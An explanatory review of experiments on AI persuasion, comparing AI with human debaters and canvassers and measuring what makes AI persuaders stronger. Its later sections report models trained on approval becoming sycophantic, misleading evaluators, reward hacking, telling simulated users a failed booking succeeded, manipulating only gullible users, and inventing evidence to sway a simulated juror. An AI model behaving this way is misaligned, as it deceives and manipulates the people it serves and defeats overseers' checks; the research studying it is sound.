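The elite debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, so they might have improved with training. For the second experiment, the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment.

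The same experiment handicapped the AI. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the elite debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. The researchers made the constrained version wait about as long as a debater would and gave it a target length. Models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

next target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

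Here E is the intended average length, M is the average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose the intended average was 51 words, and the AI had averaged 60 after 40% of the conversations. The next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained version and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI's lead depended on writing long messages, writing them quickly, or both. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

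### Do more claims cause more persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive than humans because it supplied more information. An automated system extracted the fact-checkable claims from each conversation, whose number is the persuader's information density, and compared them with web sources. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12.

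Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. It also lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them by about 7 points, and made the AI seem more human.

Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On a logarithmic scale, going from 4 claims to 12 counts as much as going from 12 to 36. The 95% interval for the 89% figure is wide, roughly 67% to 97%, because there were only 13 conditions, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

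The harder problem is that conditions with more claims also had longer messages, faster replies and often different models, any of which might persuade people. When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But a longer message could also seem more expert or leave readers less time to think of objections, and statistical adjustment can't fully separate such closely related features. A direct test would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping message length and reply speed fixed, but nobody ran one.

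The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. Constrained AI made about 12. If tripling the number of claims adds about 4 points, as the gap between the two AI versions suggests, constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than 3 points, but the two tied. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something other than the number of claims helped them.

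Chen and colleagues had a language model rate their conversations for use of named sources and numbers, and found almost no association between these ratings and how far people's attitudes moved. The ratings differ from a count of claims, and the amount of evidence in each conversation was not randomly assigned either. Still, the result makes it less likely that adding facts reliably makes a conversation more persuasive.

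More claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, but they found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If people respond to quantity, fact-checking the persuader's claims would protect them from falsehoods but might do little to reduce the persuader's influence.

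### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to getting people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. After conversations that typically lasted ten minutes, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

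| Condition | People | Increase in donations over a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 points |
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 points |

AI brought in 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. By the central estimates, AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average.

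Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk with than the canvassers. They may have rated it higher partly because they felt convinced, but there is no sign in these ratings that people gave money to the AI's cause despite disliking the conversation.

The canvassers knew the charity well but were working in an unfamiliar medium. Donating part of a small study bonus is also easier than agreeing to a monthly payment from one's own bank account. The result therefore shows that AI was better at this task, but not by how much it would outperform a canvasser at someone's door.

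### After five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The figures below are for the conversations covered by this follow-up and show effects compared with a neutral chat.

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
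|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

By the later measurement, AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Both effects may have shrunk at a similar rate, since the human effect started smaller and the later estimates are imprecise. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect remained after one month, which suggests that much of the decline comes early.

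In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom in how to analyze it than in the original experiments. But people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with human persuaders, and AI's lead on attitudes held up when the researchers adjusted for people who did not return.

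A difference of 1.5 points after several months could still matter in a close election if an AI reached enough voters. It would matter more if repeated conversations sustained or increased the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

### Pleasing the researcher

Participants may change their answers to match what they think the researchers want, without changing their minds. This could inflate the difference in effect between a persuasive conversation and a neutral chat. It is less likely to explain why AI was more persuasive than humans, because both argued for the same proposals and the researchers did not tell participants which they had talked to.

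Some participants may have guessed from the long, instant replies that they were talking to an AI. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people recognized GPT-4 about three times out of four. Those who thought they were facing an AI moved further toward their opponent's view. The researchers couldn't tell whether the belief caused the shift or whether strong arguments made people suspect an AI. When they adjusted for the belief, personalized GPT-4 was still significantly more persuasive than human opponents.

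Putting money at stake is a better way to check whether people were persuaded or just being polite. The quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues lost earnings whenever they accepted a wrong answer, and Claude still misled more of them than human persuaders did. The donors also gave up real money, although a small donation costs little and can be a way to please someone.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who only wanted to please would not still show an effect months later. This argument supports a real change of about 1.9 points on average, but it can't show whether the other 11 points were real changes of opinion that faded or polite answers that people had no reason to repeat.

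### Strangers, typing and paid attention

Text suits AI better than it suits people. Participants could not paste text, and human persuaders could not begin typing while their partner was writing. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but the rules also prevented canvassers from using the prepared answers they might use in a real text campaign. People can convey information much faster by speaking than by typing, and they can use their voice and manner. These advantages may not help them much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

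The persuaders and participants were also strangers, so neither the canvassers nor the AI began with the trust that a friend, doctor or colleague has. The trials can't show whether AI would outperform someone the listener already knows. Research on voter turnout suggests that text messages between friends can be unusually effective.

Participants were paid volunteers, earning about £12 an hour in the 2026 experiments. Payment kept them in a conversation that many people would have ignored or left. This affects results for both human and AI persuaders, so it is a bigger problem for predicting the total effect of AI persuasion than for comparing AI with humans. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion, which did not keep people on the topic this way, found a very small effect.

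## Trials of what makes an AI persuader stronger

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each feature of an AI persuader adds to its effect. In three experiments, 42,357 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, giving 76,977 responses. The researchers settled on arguing from facts and evidence, the same strategy that the AI that beat debaters and canvassers in 2026 was instructed to use.

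Participants talked with a model for about nine minutes on average. A program randomly chose the model, its instructions and whether it received personal information about the participant. Persuasive conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much each feature changed the effect.

| Feature | Change in effect, in points | 95% interval |
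|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Selecting the best of several drafts (open models) | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Selecting the best of several drafts (commercial models) | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
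| Personal data | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |

### Size and post-training

Developers pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to hold conversations and follow instructions. To isolate the effect of pre-training, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same simple chat training to different-sized open models, whose weights anyone can download. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points. The largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was pre-trained with about 5,000 times as much computing power and moved them by 8.7 points. Within this group, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points.

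For models post-trained by the companies that developed them, the estimated gain in persuasion was significantly smaller, at 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computing power (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but its persuasive effect was smaller, at 9.1 points compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o's March 2025 version. Each company post-trains its models differently, which could hide a benefit from size.

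The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. This gap is larger than the gain the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI does not publish its methods, so outsiders cannot tell which change in training was responsible.

### Training a model to persuade

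The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion, in two ways. In the simpler one, imitation, they took about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment and adjusted the open models' weights to make similar replies more likely. This had no detectable effect on persuasion, possibly because some conversations succeed because the participant is easy to persuade, and copying the persuader's words doesn't reproduce that.

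The other method, selection, did not change the persuader's weights. At each turn, the reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the best of 12 drafts in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

Selection helped the open models much more than the commercial ones. These are the effects compared with the control group, for models without imitation training:

| Model | Without selection | With selection | Gain |
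|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), second experiment | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), third experiment | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
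| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The paper's abstract reports that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That figure matches the first row, where a gain of 3.04 points is 51% of 5.93. The two open models together gained 2.32 points on average, about 32% of their baseline, and the commercial models gained 0.63 points, about 6%. The 51% therefore applies to a small, weak persuader, which selection made about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. That still matters for misuse, because people can run a model of this size without a company's safeguards.

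### Why selection helped commercial models less

A simple formula helps test the suggestion by Hackenburg and colleagues that commercial models' drafts are too much alike. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from picking one of k drafts is roughly

gain = r · σ · m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores, and m is how many standard deviations the best of k random draws typically lies above the average. The value of m is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so the extra drafts in the third experiment should have helped only slightly. Selecting among 12 drafts added 2.32 points for open models, while selecting among 20 added 0.80 for commercial models. By this rough calculation, r · σ was about 70% smaller for the commercial models.

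The researchers attribute this to a smaller σ. A smaller r, caused by a reward model that was worse at judging polished text, is an unlikely alternative because the reward model was trained largely on conversations with GPT-4o, and the August 2024 GPT-4o gained almost nothing from selection.

The table is also evidence against the possibility that commercial models were already close to the limit of what a conversation can achieve. The August 2024 GPT-4o started only about a point above Llama 405B, yet gained far less. In the third experiment, the two models that started out most persuasive also gained the most.

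The best of the three explanations is therefore that the drafts were too similar, but the evidence is indirect. The gain for any one commercial model is uncertain by about a point in either direction, and by more in the second experiment. More varied drafts would provide a better test. The system chose only among drafts written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing among drafts written under different instructions would work better.

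### Instructions and information density

In each conversation, the model received one of eight sets of instructions. The table compares them with the basic set, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The last two columns come from the third experiment, which used the newest models.

| Instruction | Change in effect, all experiments | Change in effect, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
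|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

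Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

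Because the instructions were assigned at random, the facts-and-evidence instruction must have caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But the claims may not have caused the persuasion, since the instruction may also have changed the tone or relevance of the replies. The number of claims alone doesn't explain some of the results, and what the claims are about evidently matters too. In the third experiment, telling the model to show that other people agree nearly tripled the number of claims but made it less persuasive than the basic instruction.

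Selection is an even clearer exception. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points each would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must have been favoring drafts for something else, such as better arguments or a better fit with what the participant had just said.

So information density is probably one of several causes of persuasion. Its importance also depends on the goal, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that the information strategy had no advantage in getting signatures.

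*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) helps separate the effect of giving more information from the effect of choosing it well. OpenAI's o3 model did badly at persuading a computer program that required particular facts and could penalize irrelevant ones. With human targets who held their own values, it gave large amounts of information and succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. People seem to tolerate facts that a strictly rational listener would ignore or penalize.

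Newer models may make more claims when given the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt from the 2025 trials with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 across the earlier trials. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but the study did not compare models under the same conditions.

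### Personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways for an AI to tailor its messages to individual people. They put the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details, or gave those details to the reward model. These personal details included age, gender, education, party, ideology and trust in AI.

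Personal data added an average of 0.43 points to the 8.5 points measured without it, and no method added more than a point in any experiment. The largest gains, about 0.9 points, came when open models used selection and the reward model had the personal details. The same method added only 0.35 points to commercial models in the third experiment, a gain that could be due to chance.

These results apply only to facts about the participant that were supplied in advance. Every model could already adapt to what the participant wrote during the conversation, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of tailoring. It also doesn't test a system with access to months of someone's private messages, which would reveal far more than a short questionnaire.

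### Conversation or a single message

To test whether conversation itself matters, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, and conversation added about 3 points or more to each. The paper reports these gains as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4o's gain of 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 is 48%.

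A month later, the advantage of conversation over a written message had almost disappeared. The effect of GPT-4o's conversations fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points, and that of its written message from 6.1 to 3.0. These later figures are imprecise, so a lasting advantage of up to about 2 points is still possible. But the result gives a campaign little reason to expect a conversation to have a more lasting effect than a well-written message.

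Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage even at first. They ran two American experiments, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a general message, the same in aim for everyone
- a message tailored to the participant's background and opinions
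- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which used questions to help participants talk themselves into the new position

The effects mostly ranged from 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

The result on tailoring is consistent with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, since an experiment of this size could not have detected a gain of 0.43 points. The experiment's size also partly explains the disagreement about conversation. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. If conversation had improved on their smaller effects by the same 41% to 52%, the gain would have been 1.0 to 2.1 points, which they could easily have missed.

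The two teams also tested different things. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the mental effort that an exchange demands, so they tried to keep the arguments alike in every condition. They told the interviewer not to introduce new arguments, and one-sentence summaries of the arguments overlapped strongly across conditions. Their sessions lasted a few minutes at most. The British trials compared a nine-minute conversation with a message that takes about a minute to read, so the model had much more time to make its case in conversation. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly because it carries more information. Researchers could test this by comparing a conversation with an article of the same length and detail.

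Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw their political opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. This respect rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools, where the model often argued for tolerance. After the immigration conversations, participants moved toward the other side's position but didn't think better of the people who held it.

### The cost in accuracy

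For the 2025 trials, one version of GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and another, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

Accuracy fell when models received the facts-and-evidence instruction. The table shows the third experiment, combining conversations with and without selection.

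| Model | Instruction | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Other | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| | Facts and evidence | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Other | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| | Facts and evidence | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| | Facts and evidence | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | Other | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |
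| | Facts and evidence | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% under the same instruction. Selection lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 points less accurate.

However, the trade-off has exceptions, and models can become at least modestly more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among open models with the same chat training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate, with accuracy rising by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. In the third experiment, selection made commercial models 0.80 points more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy.

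*How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that models start using weaker material once they run out of reliable facts. The table fits this idea. By a rough count (the number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate), the facts-and-evidence instruction added about 10 true claims and 8 false ones to a conversation with the March 2025 GPT-4o, and about 6 true claims and 16 false ones to a conversation with Grok-3. All three newer models ended up with 16 or 17 true claims, however many claims they made in total.

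### Does falsehood itself persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make an AI more persuasive by telling Llama 405B to use made-up information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, though the fall in persuasion could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. With around nine claims per conversation, it added one false claim in every four or five conversations.

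The researchers also compared all the experimental conditions, adjusting for the total number of claims. A larger number of false claims was not associated with more persuasion in any experiment. In the third experiment, each true claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each false claim with almost no increase. But this comparison doesn't separate accuracy from other differences between models. In the first experiment, each false claim was associated with over 2 points less persuasion, probably because the small models that made the most errors were also poor persuaders in other ways.

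In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and the number of accurate claims explained less of the variation in effect (75%) than the number of all claims (89%). The two sets of trials thus disagree about whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, but neither provides evidence that they persuade better. False claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, and a persuader could probably avoid many of them with little loss of effect.

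### Combining the strongest features

A campaign would use the best model, instructions, selection method and personal data together. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the effect of every combination they had tested. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, using predictions made from data that excluded those conversations.

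In these conversations, agreement rose by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

Combining the features evidently adds less than the sum of their separate gains. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o had already reached about 15.5 points, averaged over conversations with and without selection and personal data. An estimate from 500 conversations could easily be off by a point or more, so the other features may have added somewhat more than the measured 0.4-point difference. But anyone with access to a leading model could have got most of the effect in 2025 by writing a good prompt.

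## Models trained on human approval or simulated belief change

The persuaders in the trials above followed instructions to change people's minds. A model can also learn to influence people without such instructions if its training rewards it for winning their approval, as chatbot training commonly does.

### How approval becomes the goal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that

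P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Finally, they adjust the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly optimizes only the predicted approval. This also makes answers more correct where people can recognize a correct answer, but where they can't, a wrong answer that seems right earns the same reward as a correct one. For instance, an answer with invented references looks as well sourced as an honest one until someone looks them up, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that rating systems skip this laborious step.

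Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that even a slight bias in the ratings can grow during training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 55% of the time. Endorsements then rise to 23% of answers with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 10.

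Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the best-scoring of many drafts made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, so training on ratings can also reduce sycophancy. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply endorses a false belief, but this requires a program that can reliably detect even implied endorsement.

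*RLHS* (2025) found that ratings given right after a conversation often don't match how useful the advice was. Models trained on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing simulated consequences served people better in an online user study.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people accept more wrong answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

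| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The trained reading model gave more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Faulty programs became harder to read but often passed the few tests the students wrote.

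These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Because the bugs they describe affected the training, these models may well have fooled the evaluators, but the table is poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does.

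*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports some evidence of mild reward hacking in released open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, which nobody had deliberately corrupted. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

### Learning which users to exploit

A user who clicks "thumbs up" has often just revealed a good deal about themselves to the model, whereas paid raters usually haven't. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might do with such information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models.

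When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and reacted badly when told about it.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable, with background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn the distinction from cues unrelated to gullibility. Someone reading 20 random conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none with an exploitable user, so the pattern is easy to miss. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity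 showed no difference from the original model.

Countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task it led the trained model to switch from lying about bookings to trying to talk users out of travelling.

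The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would do so. It does show that even a very small share of such users can affect what a model learns.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally demonstrated the effects of training on approval when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because of this behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

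The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed only the new reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

The checks before release also failed. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts. But an A/B test that measures whether users like a model, like training on their approval, can't distinguish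 flattery from real help, so it could hardly have caught this fault.

OpenAI concluded that it had misinterpreted user feedback and should have given the testers more weight. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### What flattery does to judgement

Controlled experiments have since measured how sycophantic answers affect people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

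The researchers then randomly assigned people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI advice about a personal conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The table compares the sycophantic condition with the non-sycophantic one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
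|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects, about 1 point and half a point on seven-point scales. The effects did not depend significantly on the reply's style or on whether people thought a human had written it.

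In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply told people they were wrong. The gap therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and can't show how either compares with getting no advice. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized.

Participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, participants also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Training a model on those ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to make amends.

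Political opinions may respond similarly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they concluded that people prefer sycophantic chatbots and fail to notice the sycophancy, which risks creating "echo chambers". This influence differs in kind from that of the AI campaigners, who mostly argued against what people already believed.

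*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) observes that a chatbot will probably agree with a user who thinks films are getting longer, and also with one who thinks they are getting shorter. Users can therefore learn very little from its agreement, but someone who sees only one of these replies can easily mistake it for evidence.

Longer exposure may also affect how people feel about each other. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships.

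### Training a model to convince a simulated juror

Changing beliefs can also be the explicit goal of training. In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reported what happened when they rewarded small language models only for persuasion. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model they trained, the sender, played the prosecutor and could use only a supplied list of evidence, which made invented facts easier to identify than in an open debate. A larger language model, the receiver, played a juror. After each of three rounds, it reported its probability of convicting, μ, and the sender's reward was essentially the final probability minus the starting one:

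reward = μ₃ − μ₀

With a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, the average gain before training was 0.49 for a sender with 4 billion parameters and 0.37 for one with 8 billion. After 100 training steps, both averaged 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9.

Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The senders also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The average number of different misaligned strategies per trial, out of 11 the researchers defined, rose by more than 25%. The smaller sender used false information in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a stubborn one. The senders also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

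Some honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, so training could reinforce whichever effective strategy was easiest to find. Not every invention was a knowing lie. When the researchers asked the senders whether particular invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognizing them as false.

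Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Telling the senders which strategies were acceptable, or first training them on honest examples, helped at first, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued. Teaching them to detect invented claims made them nearly perfect at detection but barely changed how often they used misaligned strategies. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better. A strategy then increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability of convicting by more than 0.3.

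| Remedy, after 200 training steps | Change in misaligned strategies (4B and 8B senders) | Improvement in persuasion (4B and 8B senders) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% and −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
| Guidance, penalty and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% and −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |

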